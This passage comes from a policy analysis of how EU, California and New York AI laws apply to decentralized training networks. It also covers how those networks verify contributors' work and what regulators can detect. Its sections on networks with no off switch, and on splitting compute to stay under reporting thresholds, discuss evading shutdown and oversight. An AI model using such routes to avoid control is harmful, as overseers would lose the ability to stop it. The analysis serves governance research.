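The model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold, but no newcomer added more than a third of the compute used to train the model it started from. The guidelines don't make clear whether "original model" means the previous version or the first one. If it means the first, each newcomer can add only about 3 × 10^23, and the relay needs about 30 of them, still far fewer than Teutonic-I had. The Commission could argue that the entrants were working on behalf of whoever ran the contest, so their additions would belong to a single provider. That seems the better reading when somebody sets the rules and picks the winners, but it doesn't cover strangers who happen to build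 on one another's releases.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 uses a different term, "frontier developer", which the text archived by AGORA defines as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The person must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same definition, but the two laws differ in ways that matter to a network. The comparison below uses the New York text in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

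| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a "person" | Not defined in the act | Includes associations and any "group of persons acting in concert" |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
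| Registration | None | Large developers must file and renew a disclosure statement, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day |
| Universities | No exemption | Exemption for academic research by accredited New York colleges |

A contributor with a thousandth of the chips has not used 10^26 operations, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. The coordinator is the natural candidate for developer because it initiates the training and intends to use everyone's combined compute. The coordinator could object that the contributors used the chips, but under that reading a run with enough hardware owners would have no developer, which can't be what the legislature meant.

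Under New York's definition of a person, contributors who act in concert can also count as the frontier developer as a group. It is unclear how much agreement that takes. The 30 approved companies and individuals behind INTELLECT-1 knew they were working on one project under Prime Intellect's direction. Anonymous peers who follow a protocol for payment are less closely connected, though they too are deliberately training the same model.

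The New York law also applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. Read literally, that wording could bring an entire international training run under the law because of one contributor's server in Buffalo.

For a network without much revenue, the practical consequences are modest. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need to write a safety framework, and the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. Neither law specifies whether newly issued tokens count as revenue. If a group counts as one person, it is also unclear whether its revenue includes the sales of every company in it.

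The other duties assume the developer is an ordinary company. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so they don't cover volunteers or anonymous peers. New York's disclosure statement requires a principal address, three contact people and, for private companies, a list of everyone who owns at least 5 percent. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced the unit on 17 November.

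Both laws treat modified models differently from the EU. They count compute from the original training run toward a model's total, so a model can count as a frontier model after a week of fine-tuning if its base took more than 10^26 operations. But whoever did the fine-tuning is a frontier developer only if they used that much compute. The more natural reading is that inherited compute doesn't count as the modifier's own, but the wording also allows the opposite reading.

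### Four runs, four answers

None of the public runs came near 10^26 operations, so the last column below assumes a run of the same kind above that level.

| Run | EU provider | Frontier developer if the run were large enough |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Below 10^23 FLOP; otherwise Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Covenant AI |
| INTELLECT-2 | Alibaba for the original model, nobody for the changes | Probably not Prime Intellect, unless its own share passed 10^26 |
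| Hypothetical network with no coordinator | Possibly the group, possibly nobody | Whoever launched it, or in New York the group |

Prime Intellect approved the contributors to INTELLECT-1, directed the run and released the model under its own name. A larger run would have fitted the Commission's example of a consortium with a coordinator almost exactly, and the companies that lent servers would have had no duties.

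Covenant AI counts as the developer of Covenant-72B, even though anyone with the right hardware could contribute to training. It chose the architecture and the text, wrote the scoring rules, extended the training schedule when too few peers took part, and published the weights. The model took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is above the lower European threshold. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Covenant AI announced this model in March 2026, when the duties for new models already applied. Even if the license qualifies for the open-source exemption, Covenant AI still owes a copyright policy and a training summary for EU users.

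In the fourth case, suppose an anonymous programmer publishes software that lets strangers train a model. A program on a blockchain admits contributors, token holders vote on the model's size and data, and the finished weights appear in the participants' shared storage. No company's name is on the model. The group might count as an "other body" that develops and releases it, although it may have neither a name nor a trademark. A person who copies the weights to a public repository didn't develop the model, and a company that later builds it into a product is normally responsible for the product but not the model.

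The European guidelines do shift the duty downstream in one situation. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there becomes the model's provider. An ownerless network could therefore pass on its duties by adding one line to its license. The regulator could at least find that company, but the company would have no records of the training.

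California's test works better here if the programmer launched the run with a fixed plan to use more than 10^26 operations, since that person initiated the training and intended to use that much compute. If the software trains for as long as people keep joining, it is hard to say that anyone intended a particular total.

Every public run so far has had an organizer. Even Nous Research's Psyche, which uses a blockchain program as its coordinator, had a company that chose the model and the data and approved the participants.

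### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

The formal roles in a network may not match who controls it. A dispute at Bittensor in April 2026 gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of this. Bittensor's subnets are nominally independent projects on a network that no single party owns. Covenant AI left the network on 9 April, a month after announcing Covenant-72B. Its founder, Sam Dare, argued that Bittensor's promise that no entity controls it was a lie. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) takes its title from his statement.

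Upgrades to the network need the approval of a "triumvirate", three people who jointly hold the keys. Dare alleged that co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of four actions against Covenant AI:

- suspending token payments to its subnets
- removing its power to moderate its own community channels
- deprecating its subnet infrastructure without agreement
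- selling tokens visibly during disputes to put economic pressure on the company

Steeves denied the specific accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he could not suspend payments. He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's three subnets because, by his account, the subnets were not running, and the sales reduced their payments as any holder's sale would. He put the sales at less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts he considered honest criticism, but said he later restored that power. He said he didn't know what the infrastructure claim meant, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

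Other subnet owners mostly sided with the network. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* describes many statements rejecting Dare's account, but the owners' projects depend on Bittensor's reputation, and TAO Daily is a Bittensor community outlet. The token's price fell 15 percent within two hours of the announcement, so its holders had money at stake in which account people believed.

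Steeves's actions after the exit are better evidence of his influence than either side's statements. Within four days, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*, he had rebuilt subnet 3 with a new name and a new training method. Within a week he had also presented a new rule for the whole network. Under the rule, described in TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction*, owners would lock up their own tokens for a fixed period to show commitment, and others could lock tokens in support of them. One critic objected that disgruntled contributors could use this to depose an owner. Steeves clearly had far more influence than an ordinary token holder, though none of this proves that he could change the network alone.

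Legally, though, influencing a network is different from controlling a model. Neither side claimed that Steeves had chosen Covenant-72B's data, changed its weights or decided when to release it. His disputed powers concerned money and where the run happened, which makes him closer to an investor or a landlord than a developer. Covenant AI could also leave and keep its claim to the model. These facts support treating it as the provider even if all of Dare's accusations are true. The rebuilt subnet is less clear, because Steeves set up the contest himself while another company, Dendrite Holdings, published the resulting model. He would be the more likely frontier developer under California's test, while Dendrite Holdings would be the more likely provider under the European test.

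The episode is also a warning against relying on a network's description of itself as ownerless. A regulator would need to find out who can change the software, stop the payments or replace the coordinator.

### What courts have done with ownerless organizations

No court has yet decided who is responsible for a model trained by a network with no owner. The closest precedents are American cases about decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. In a DAO, token holders vote on decisions, and software on a blockchain carries out many of them.

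In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO over a blockchain platform that offered leveraged trading without registering. The platform's two founders had transferred control from their company to the DAO, hoping, by the CFTC's account, to put it beyond the reach of regulators. The founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC's order also held them liable for the DAO's own violations because they had voted their tokens.

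In the case against the DAO itself, *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco let the agency deliver its complaint through an online forum and the help chat on the DAO's website. He then ruled that the agency could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a legal category for groups that act together without forming a company. The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and take down its website.

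In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on Lido's token sued the DAO and four of its large backers. Lido runs a service that pools people's cryptocurrency so they can earn rewards. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same district, found it plausible that Lido DAO was a general partnership under California law. Such a partnership exists when two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they meant to form one, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. The judge let the case proceed against the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly as alleged partners, but dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege enough about its involvement.

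These cases suggest that contributors' legal risk depends on what they do besides supplying chips. Someone who rents a server to a network at a fixed price is a supplier. Someone who earns tokens, votes on which model to train next and shares in the profits looks much more like a partner, and could be liable for all of a large judgment despite contributing a thousandth of the compute. A person who owns many tokens but never votes might not be liable. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the Ooki action partly because she thought it punished people for taking part in governance.

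The analogy has limits. Ooki was a default judgment, so nobody contested the merits, and the Lido decision only allowed a lawsuit to continue. Both came from trial courts and concerned financial law. A volunteer network that makes no profit would not be a partnership, and California gives members of non-profit associations some protection from the association's debts. Contributors can also reduce the risk by setting up a company or foundation to run the network, which would give the regulator a legal entity to deal with.

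Such a judgment would rarely come from SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because only state authorities can seek their civil penalties, and only against large developers. A private lawsuit after a serious accident is a more likely source. An anonymous contributor in another country may feel safe from both kinds of case. No one appeared for the DAO in the Ooki case, and the judgment shows that winning against an ownerless group can be easier than collecting from it.

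### The no-off-switch problem

A court order to stop training works only if somebody can carry it out. In a conventional run, the company can shut down its cluster. In a network where machines find one another, replace those that fail and let new ones join without approval, no participant can stop the rest. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, called this the "No-Off Problem" in his 2024 paper on Protocol Learning, his term for training by incentivized networks.

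Kryś and colleagues explain how decentralized networks could make AI harder to control than open weights alone. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but running a large model for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in data centers, where a government can intervene. A network that pooled its members' machines to run the model as well as train it would remove that point of intervention. Kryś and colleagues add that the problem is worse for AI agents, which act on their own over long periods, and that the decentralized AI community recognizes the problem but has no clear solution.

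Long nevertheless argues that open protocols lower the overall risk compared with today's centralized development because the training is transparent, many people share in governing it, and access to the results is not limited to a few companies. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Pluralis builds such networks, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

The case for transparency is fairly strong. Anyone could learn Covenant-72B's size, method and approximate amount of training text, while the leading companies publish much less about their models. Researchers could also look for dangerous capabilities during training instead of waiting for a release. But a network is transparent only if its designers choose to make it so. Long's paper also argues that networks need models that no participant can extract, so that contributors can earn money from them. Outsiders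 couldn't freely study the weights of such a model.

The Bittensor dispute, in which people with a large stake could not agree on who controlled the network, makes shared governance harder to defend. Kryś and colleagues note that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from being dominated by a few AI companies. But wider access also gives these models to people who would misuse them, and a network that can't exclude a contributor will usually struggle to exclude a user.

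None of Long's three reasons shows that a network could stop a run that turned out to be dangerous. Shared governance might make stopping slower, since members who are earning tokens would have to vote against their own income. Members could still disable an unextractable model if enough of them left, but no government or safety team could make that happen by itself.

So far, every public run could have been stopped. Nous Research apparently let Consilience lapse after 6 percent of its planned training, and Macrocosmos stopped Orion-100B after two days because of the cost. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B itself, and Covenant-72B's peers relied on Cloudflare's storage. Ending payments could also stop a run, since most contributors would presumably leave. But a stopped run can be replaced quickly. Subnet 3 had a new training method four days after its coordinator left.

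The danger also depends on how capable these models are. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the leading companies and society develops good enough defenses. Covenant-72B was at least three years behind, so the problem is small for now.

Lawmakers are considering rules about shutting models down. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, writes that the governor's order of September 2026 told state agencies to develop recommendations on "kill switches", and expects some version to become law. A strict version would in effect ban ownerless training above its threshold, because a network without an off switch could not comply. It would affect existing networks much less, because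 their coordinators can already stop a run.

### Better places to put the duty

The current definitions work well for coordinated runs but badly for others. Legislators could attach the duties to something other than a model's compute or publisher, and California's yearly review of its definitions gives them a regular chance to do so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make carefully.

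The existing $500 million revenue test is a rule based on the company. It is simple, spares small firms, and covers rich companies whatever methods they use. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York replaced the act's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The change aligned the two states' laws, but it removed a definition that could have covered a network with a great deal of compute and no sales.

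California relies on companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, and has government bodies check their claims. A loose network may have no safety team. Company-based rules are therefore a sensible way to cover the largest laboratories, but they can't be the only rules if networks ever reach the same scale. The legislature seems to have expected something similar, since it wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

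Placing duties on whoever starts a run fits the evidence best, since every large public run has had an identifiable coordinator. The coordinator knows the planned size of the model and the amount of training text, and can act before any harm occurs. SB 53 already includes anyone who "initiated the training", so the main change needed is to make the duties meaningful for coordinators with little revenue.

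A good version of the rule would define starting a run as choosing the model and data and opening it to contributors. Writing the software should not count, or the researchers who invented DiLoCo would answer for every network that uses it. The rule would also need to cover coordinators who leave. Covenant AI left Bittensor after its model was finished, but a company could leave halfway through a run while its peers keep training. Legislators could keep the original coordinator responsible until a named successor accepts the duties, which would also give coordinators a reason to build in a way to stop the run.

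This would not catch an anonymous programmer who launches a network and disappears. It might also encourage coordinators to hide, since being identifiable would make them liable. Light duties, such as registering a contact person and publishing the planned compute, would reduce that incentive.

The European rules mainly impose duties when a model is released, although the duty to notify begins earlier. A release is public, usually carries a name, and is when most people first gain access to the model. Imposing duties at release also avoids burdening experiments that come to nothing, as several decentralized runs have.

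Identifying the developer at release comes late for dangerous models, because nobody can withdraw open weights once they are published. It also fails if there is no distinct release. Peers in a training run already hold the current weights, and a network that runs the model for paying users might never publish them. The European Commission would probably treat paid access as placing the model on the market, but it would still have to identify the provider.

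Model repositories are not providers themselves, but they could require a named provider and a compute figure for any model above a threshold, much as app stores require a named seller. Few models would be large enough to qualify, and the added work for each would be small. Networks could still avoid the requirement by sharing files directly, but they would reach fewer users.

The most workable approach is probably to put the main duties on whoever starts a training run and to use the model's release as a second check. These measures would leave fully ownerless networks to the courts, which have so far looked for the people who took an active part. Unless someone builds such a network at scale, that gap does not justify imposing duties on every contributor, since most know little about the model beyond the work assigned to their machine.

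## How networks check the work their members submit

A company can read the logs in its own data center, but the coordinator of an open network may know little about what contributors' machines do. For example, a stranger might upload a file and claim that it took 20 minutes of computing.

Members sometimes submit bad files by mistake. A chip can produce wrong numbers without crashing, and a machine that loses its connection may keep training an outdated copy of the model. Payment adds a motive for fraud. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* points out that a contributor who passes off false work as real collects the reward without the cost of doing the work. Some people cheat even when they aren't paid. *GPT@home*, an article by Gensyn, a company that develops decentralized training, notes that some volunteers cheated on SETI@home, an unpaid project that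 searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life.

One bad update can also spoil everyone else's work, because networks usually combine updates by averaging. If 19 peers send 0.1 for some weight and the twentieth sends 1,000, the average is about 50. Researchers have designed averaging rules that resist such outliers, and the Protocol Learning paper cites a proof that covers networks with up to about 9 percent faulty or hostile members. These rules don't extend to models that a network splits among machines.

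### Gauntlet: does the update help?

Covenant AI's scoring software, Gauntlet, measures what an update does to the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an early version. Each contributor, or peer, uploads its compressed pseudo-gradient during a short window at the end of the round. A validator then takes a random sample of training text and computes:

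score = loss of the shared model − loss after a small step along the peer's update

A positive score means the update helped. The step is smaller than a real training step because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many, and a full step would often increase the loss.

These scores vary between rounds even when a peer changes nothing, and a validator has time to test only a few peers each round (five in the first live run). The ranking of peers within a round is more dependable, so Gauntlet feeds the ranks into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which builds a stable rating for each peer over many rounds.

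A copy of another peer's update would also lower the loss. To catch copyists, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text every round, and the validator scores the update on both that text and random text. Training lowers the loss most on text the model has just seen, so an honest peer's update should usually score better on its assigned text. Gauntlet records +1 when it does and −1 when it doesn't, and keeps a running average, which rises above zero for honest peers and stays near zero for peers that ignored their assignment. A peer's final score is this average multiplied by its rating, so a copyist earns almost nothing even if its updates are excellent.

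Checks that need less compute cover more peers. They look for late, missing or badly formatted files, and compare a few of a peer's weights with the validator's to see whether the peer's model has fallen behind. Each failure cuts the peer's running average by a quarter, so five in a row leave less than a quarter of it.

Payment rises with the square of a peer's lead over the lowest-scoring peer, so a peer with three times the lead earns nine times as much. This is meant to encourage the owner of ten GPUs to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones.

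In simulations, a peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round earned a clearly higher rating than one that trained on 400,000, and the rating of a peer three rounds out of date quickly dropped. The first live run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds, using the 15 best peers in each. The model scored within half a point of a conventionally trained model on each of three benchmarks.

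Nobody has published Gauntlet's error rates. Covenant-72B's network left out an average of 7.5 submissions per round, but these included honest work as well as copies and faulty work, because Lidin and colleagues deliberately kept more peers active than the 20 places available. The Gauntlet team says that some malicious peers may escape detection, and that a harmful update can be included once before the peer's rating falls. Covenant-72B's software limited the damage by rescaling updates relative to their median size, so that no single peer could dominate the average.

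Networks also need to check their validators. On Bittensor, validators must stake tokens that they can lose for dishonest scoring, and the network combines the scores of several validators. In the first live run, however, a single validator, the one with the largest stake, chose the list of accepted peers. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) proves for a different design that honest scoring is a validator's best strategy whatever the others do. The proof assumes that all honest validators would compute exactly the same score for a finished model.

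### Psyche's witnesses: did the result arrive?

The blockchain program that coordinates Nous Research's Psyche network picks some nodes at random as witnesses to confirm that the other nodes shared their results. Nous Research explains that a witness records this in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each turn a result into a position in the row, and the witness sets those bits to 1. If any of a result's bits is still 0, the result never arrived, and if all are 1, it almost certainly did, though other results may have set the same bits by chance.

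Witnesses send the coordinating program Bloom filters, which are compact records of the files that arrived, and the run pauses if too few witnesses report. This check uses few resources, but a Bloom filter shows only that a file arrived, and the file could contain nonsense.

Nous proposes testing the contents by having other nodes repeat some of the work and compare the answers. Two honest nodes won't match exactly, because chips round differently and each node's compressed message depends on its own slightly different copy of the model. Nous therefore measures similarity in three ways. One, the Jaccard index, divides the number of entries two messages share by the number that appear in either. If one node sends entries 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other sends 2, 3, 4 and 5, the index is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

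The similarity threshold is hard to set because a strict one rejects honest nodes and a loose one lets an attacker gradually steer the model. Nous has published no error rates and describes practical verification as an open problem. Consilience admitted only approved participants, which made the problem less urgent.

### Proof-of-learning: can somebody repeat the steps?

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues had already proposed that whoever trains a model keep a log that lets others repeat the training. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which data each step used, a signature of that data, and the settings. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps, and checks that the result is within a given distance of the next saved set.

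Repeating all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, so the verifier repeats only the intervals in which the weights moved most. Genuine updates tend to be small, and Jia and colleagues expect a forger's errors to show up most clearly in large updates. A model that starts from existing weights needs a proof for those weights too, which would give a regulator a documented history of forks.

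Storage is a problem at scale. Saving Covenant-72B's shared weights after each of its 6,190 rounds would take about 900 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set both the permitted distance and the number of intervals to check. They also argued that forging a log takes at least as much work as training, but Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) report in *Verde* that researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) identifies an underlying weakness in the test, which reduces the difference between two huge sets of weights to a single number, so several different sets can pass. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both robustness against forgery and scaling to large models as unsolved.

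Several later methods try to do better. Proof-of-training-data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, tests whether each saved model has partly memorized the text it was supposedly just trained on, much as Gauntlet's assigned-text check does. Cryptographic proofs guarantee mathematically that a computation ran correctly, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Proving one training step of a model with 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes. Even for a model that small, proving as many steps as Covenant-72B's training used would take more than five years.

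### Verde: where do two answers first differ?

Gensyn's Verde requires identical results, not just similar ones. A client sends the same training program, with fixed starting weights, data and settings, to at least two providers. If their final weights match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee finds the first point where the two computations diverged and reruns only that piece.

Suppose the program has 8,000 steps, and each provider has saved its state at 20 evenly spaced points:

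1. Both send the referee a hash of each saved state, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the state changes. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The providers rerun those 400 steps with 20 new saving points, which narrows it to 20 steps. One more round narrows it to a single step.
3. The providers send hashes for every operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first mismatch, repeats the operation, and sees who was wrong.

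The reruns add less than 6 percent to a provider's work if it saves the model's state at 20 points, and about 1 percent if it saves at 100, though 100 saved states of an 8-billion-parameter model take up several terabytes. The referee uses about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

All this depends on honest providers getting identical bits. Computers round after every addition, so the order matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the 1 disappears when the computer rounds the inner sum. Different chips add numbers in different orders. Gensyn's RepOps library forces one order everywhere, which slows the chips down:

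| Task | Chip | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Training, 1 billion parameters | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| Fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

With two providers, the best of these cases takes 2 × 1.67 ≈ 3.3 times the computing of an ordinary run. A network that checked everything this way would have less than a third of its hardware's capacity left for the model itself. Checking a random sample of jobs would be cheaper. (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh get matching results by computing at higher precision and recording how borderline numbers were rounded. Their training takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but the method stores 18 megabytes per step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and, Arun and colleagues object, doesn't guarantee a match.)

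Verde offers a stronger guarantee than the other schemes: the client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee accepts a wrong result. The current software also works only when each provider uses a single GPU with 32-bit numbers, which rules out contributors like Covenant-72B's, who each have at least eight GPUs.

### TOPLOC: did this model process the text?

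Reinforcement learning needs a different check, because contributors submit generated text instead of weight updates. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Prime Intellect used in INTELLECT-2. For each token, a model's last layer produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's software takes the 128 largest and encodes their positions and values in a polynomial. The proof is 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the numbers for 32 tokens. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

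A validator feeds the finished text through the model and compares the 128 largest values it gets with those in the proof. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a set of digits. The proof passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the digits are close on average.

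| Case | Exponents that differed, of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Same model, secretly altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed cases. They set the limits using error statistics from some of the same experiments, so a test on fresh cases would be more convincing, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. Small changes such as light fine-tuning, minor prompt edits, and using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers are harder to detect.

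TOPLOC can show that text passed through the model, but not that the model chose the words. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added a check on the probability the model assigned to each chosen token. They also used a formula to assign each contributor's problems so that nobody could pick easy ones. Producing the proofs slowed generation by about 1 percent, and validators usually finished checking within a minute.

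Validators checked only a random sample. A contributor whose file failed lost its place and was "slashed", which normally means losing a deposit. Sampling works if the penalty is large enough. Let r be the payment for a batch, c the cost of doing it honestly, s the deposit and p the share of batches that validators check. On average, cheating pays less than honest work when:

p × (r + s) > c

With a payment of 1, a cost of 0.8 and a deposit of 7, checking more than 10 percent of batches is enough to make honest work more profitable than cheating. Without a deposit, validators would have to check more than 80 percent. INTELLECT-2's validators were among Prime Intellect's trusted machines, so contributors had to trust the company.

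### What a regulator could learn from the records

Networks built these checks to pay contributors fairly and protect the model, while a regulator applying a compute threshold needs a number of FLOP.

| Scheme | What a passed check shows | What it adds to a FLOP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | The update lowered the loss | A count of accepted updates, but not the work behind each |
| Psyche's witnesses | The result reached other nodes | A count of delivered results |
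| Proof-of-learning | The logged steps lead to roughly the same weights | Steps and tokens, if the log is genuine |
| Verde | The agreed program ran exactly | The program's full FLOP, if one provider was honest |
| TOPLOC | The text passed through the right model | About 2 FLOP per parameter for each accepted token |

Peers in Gauntlet could change their own code, so Lidin and colleagues could say only that the 1.2-billion-parameter model had trained on 100 to 200 billion tokens. The midpoint, 150 billion, could be wrong by a third, slightly more than the 30 percent margin that the European Commission accepts.

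The checks catch contributors who claim more work than they did, whereas a regulator would worry about someone underreporting the network's computing to stay below a threshold. None of the five schemes would detect computing that nobody submitted. Payment helps a little, since contributors want credit for their work, and a coordinator who kept some of it off the record would have to reward them another way.

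A blockchain identifies contributors by keys, not names. The ledger for INTELLECT-2 recorded each worker's contributions and who owned the run, but it identified them by cryptographic addresses. Only Prime Intellect's server had access to the machines' internet addresses. The lack of names matters more for assigning responsibility than for measuring compute, because the total doesn't depend on who did the work.

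Covenant-72B is the best test of what an outsider can reconstruct about a training run. Anyone can count its 72,747,327,488 parameters from the published weights. The saved versions of the model are numbered up to round 6,190. The blockchain shows at least 70 peer IDs, and Lidin and colleagues report an average of 24.4 active peers per round. Evidence about the hardware and the text each peer processed is weaker, because it comes from the project's instructions to its peers.

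Even so, these figures place the run between the two European thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The hardware estimate of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP assumed 30 percent utilization. Raising that to 60 percent, the top of the usual range, gives an upper limit of about 2.3 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the higher threshold. Some early rounds were longer and some peers had more chips, but the average peer would have needed about 35 B200s to reach 10^25. The total would fall below 10^23 only if accepted peers had done about a fifth of their expected work, which is hard to believe because the model performs about as well as conventional ones of its size.

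Outsiders can rarely make such an estimate for a closed model, but Covenant-72B's public record is still incomplete. Covenant AI adapted the model for conversation on its own machines, so the record contains no peer activity for that stage. The stage used only about 1 percent of the total compute, but a developer that ran a long stage of reinforcement learning the same way could leave far more compute out of the record. Contributors also keep the updates in their own storage folders and can delete them.

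A regulator could ask for better records at modest cost. Repeating one peer's work for one round of Covenant-72B would take an eight-chip server 20 minutes and cost about $17 at Cruz's estimated rental price. An auditor could repeat 100 randomly chosen contributions for about $1,700. If all 100 matched, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 percent of the contributions were false. Peers would have to publish hashes of their logs after each round and keep the logs until the auditor had chosen a sample. They would also need to save their optimizer's running averages, nearly 600 gigabytes per peer.

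Gauntlet's designers deliberately let peers improve their own code, and they credit that freedom for the first live run's fast early progress. A network that wanted an auditable total would have to give up some of that freedom, because every peer would have to run the same program.

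## What a regulator can see from outside

Outsiders can estimate Covenant-72B's compute because Covenant AI announced the run and published the weights. A developer who wanted to avoid a compute threshold would do neither, and a regulator could then enforce the threshold only if somebody noticed the run.

Open networks are unlikely to train in secret, because they have to advertise for contributors. Requests to join Pluralis-8B came from 612 internet addresses, which was possible only because Pluralis had announced it publicly. An undeclared run would more likely come from one well-funded developer who controls all the hardware and divides the work among several sites or cloud accounts. Researchers use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training workload so that each part stays below a reporting limit.

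### Runs that announce themselves

With a public run, the regulator mainly has to check a published figure. The weights show N, the number of parameters, but not D, the number of training tokens. The regulator can still work backwards from a threshold. For a model of Covenant-72B's size to reach 10^25 FLOP, it would need:

D = 10^25 ÷ (6 × 72.7 billion) ≈ 23 trillion tokens

That is about 20 times what Covenant AI reported, and the network would have needed more than five years of continuous training to process it. The calculation covers only pre-training, so the regulator would still have to ask the developer about any reinforcement learning on private machines.

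Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to back such questions with penalties. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a small coordinator it would be €15 million. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk.

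The Commission can use these powers only once somebody has identified a model or a provider. The Act doesn't require cloud companies or chip owners to report large training jobs, so it does little to help the Commission find a run that nobody has announced.

### What cloud companies record

Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they know which chips each customer rented and for how long. They also monitor electricity use and network traffic to keep their equipment running. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that governments use these records, much as they already rely on airlines and banks. Airlines check identities, keep passenger records and refuse boarding in specified cases. A cloud company would protect customers' models from theft, keep usage records, check customers' claims, and cut off those who broke the rules. The proposal also covers companies that train on their own data centers,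 which could otherwise avoid the rules by not counting themselves as customers.

A company can use such records to estimate how much compute a customer used, and can often infer whether the work was training. Without access to the code and data, it can't tell what text the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by how close they are to use, and rates billing records as ready now. It reports that software has recognized AI training from readings such as power consumption and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested this software on customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when training runs across several cloud companies.

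Even software that identified large-scale training with 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose one job in 1,000 is large-scale training, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of both training and ordinary jobs. Out of 1,000 jobs, it would flag about 50 ordinary ones along with the real one. A flag is therefore a reason to question the customer but isn't evidence of a violation.

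Usage records are of little use if nobody knows who the customer is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks modeled on those in banking. Cloud companies would verify customers who used more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report those who matched a high-risk profile to the US Commerce Department. The companies can calculate the amount from their bills:

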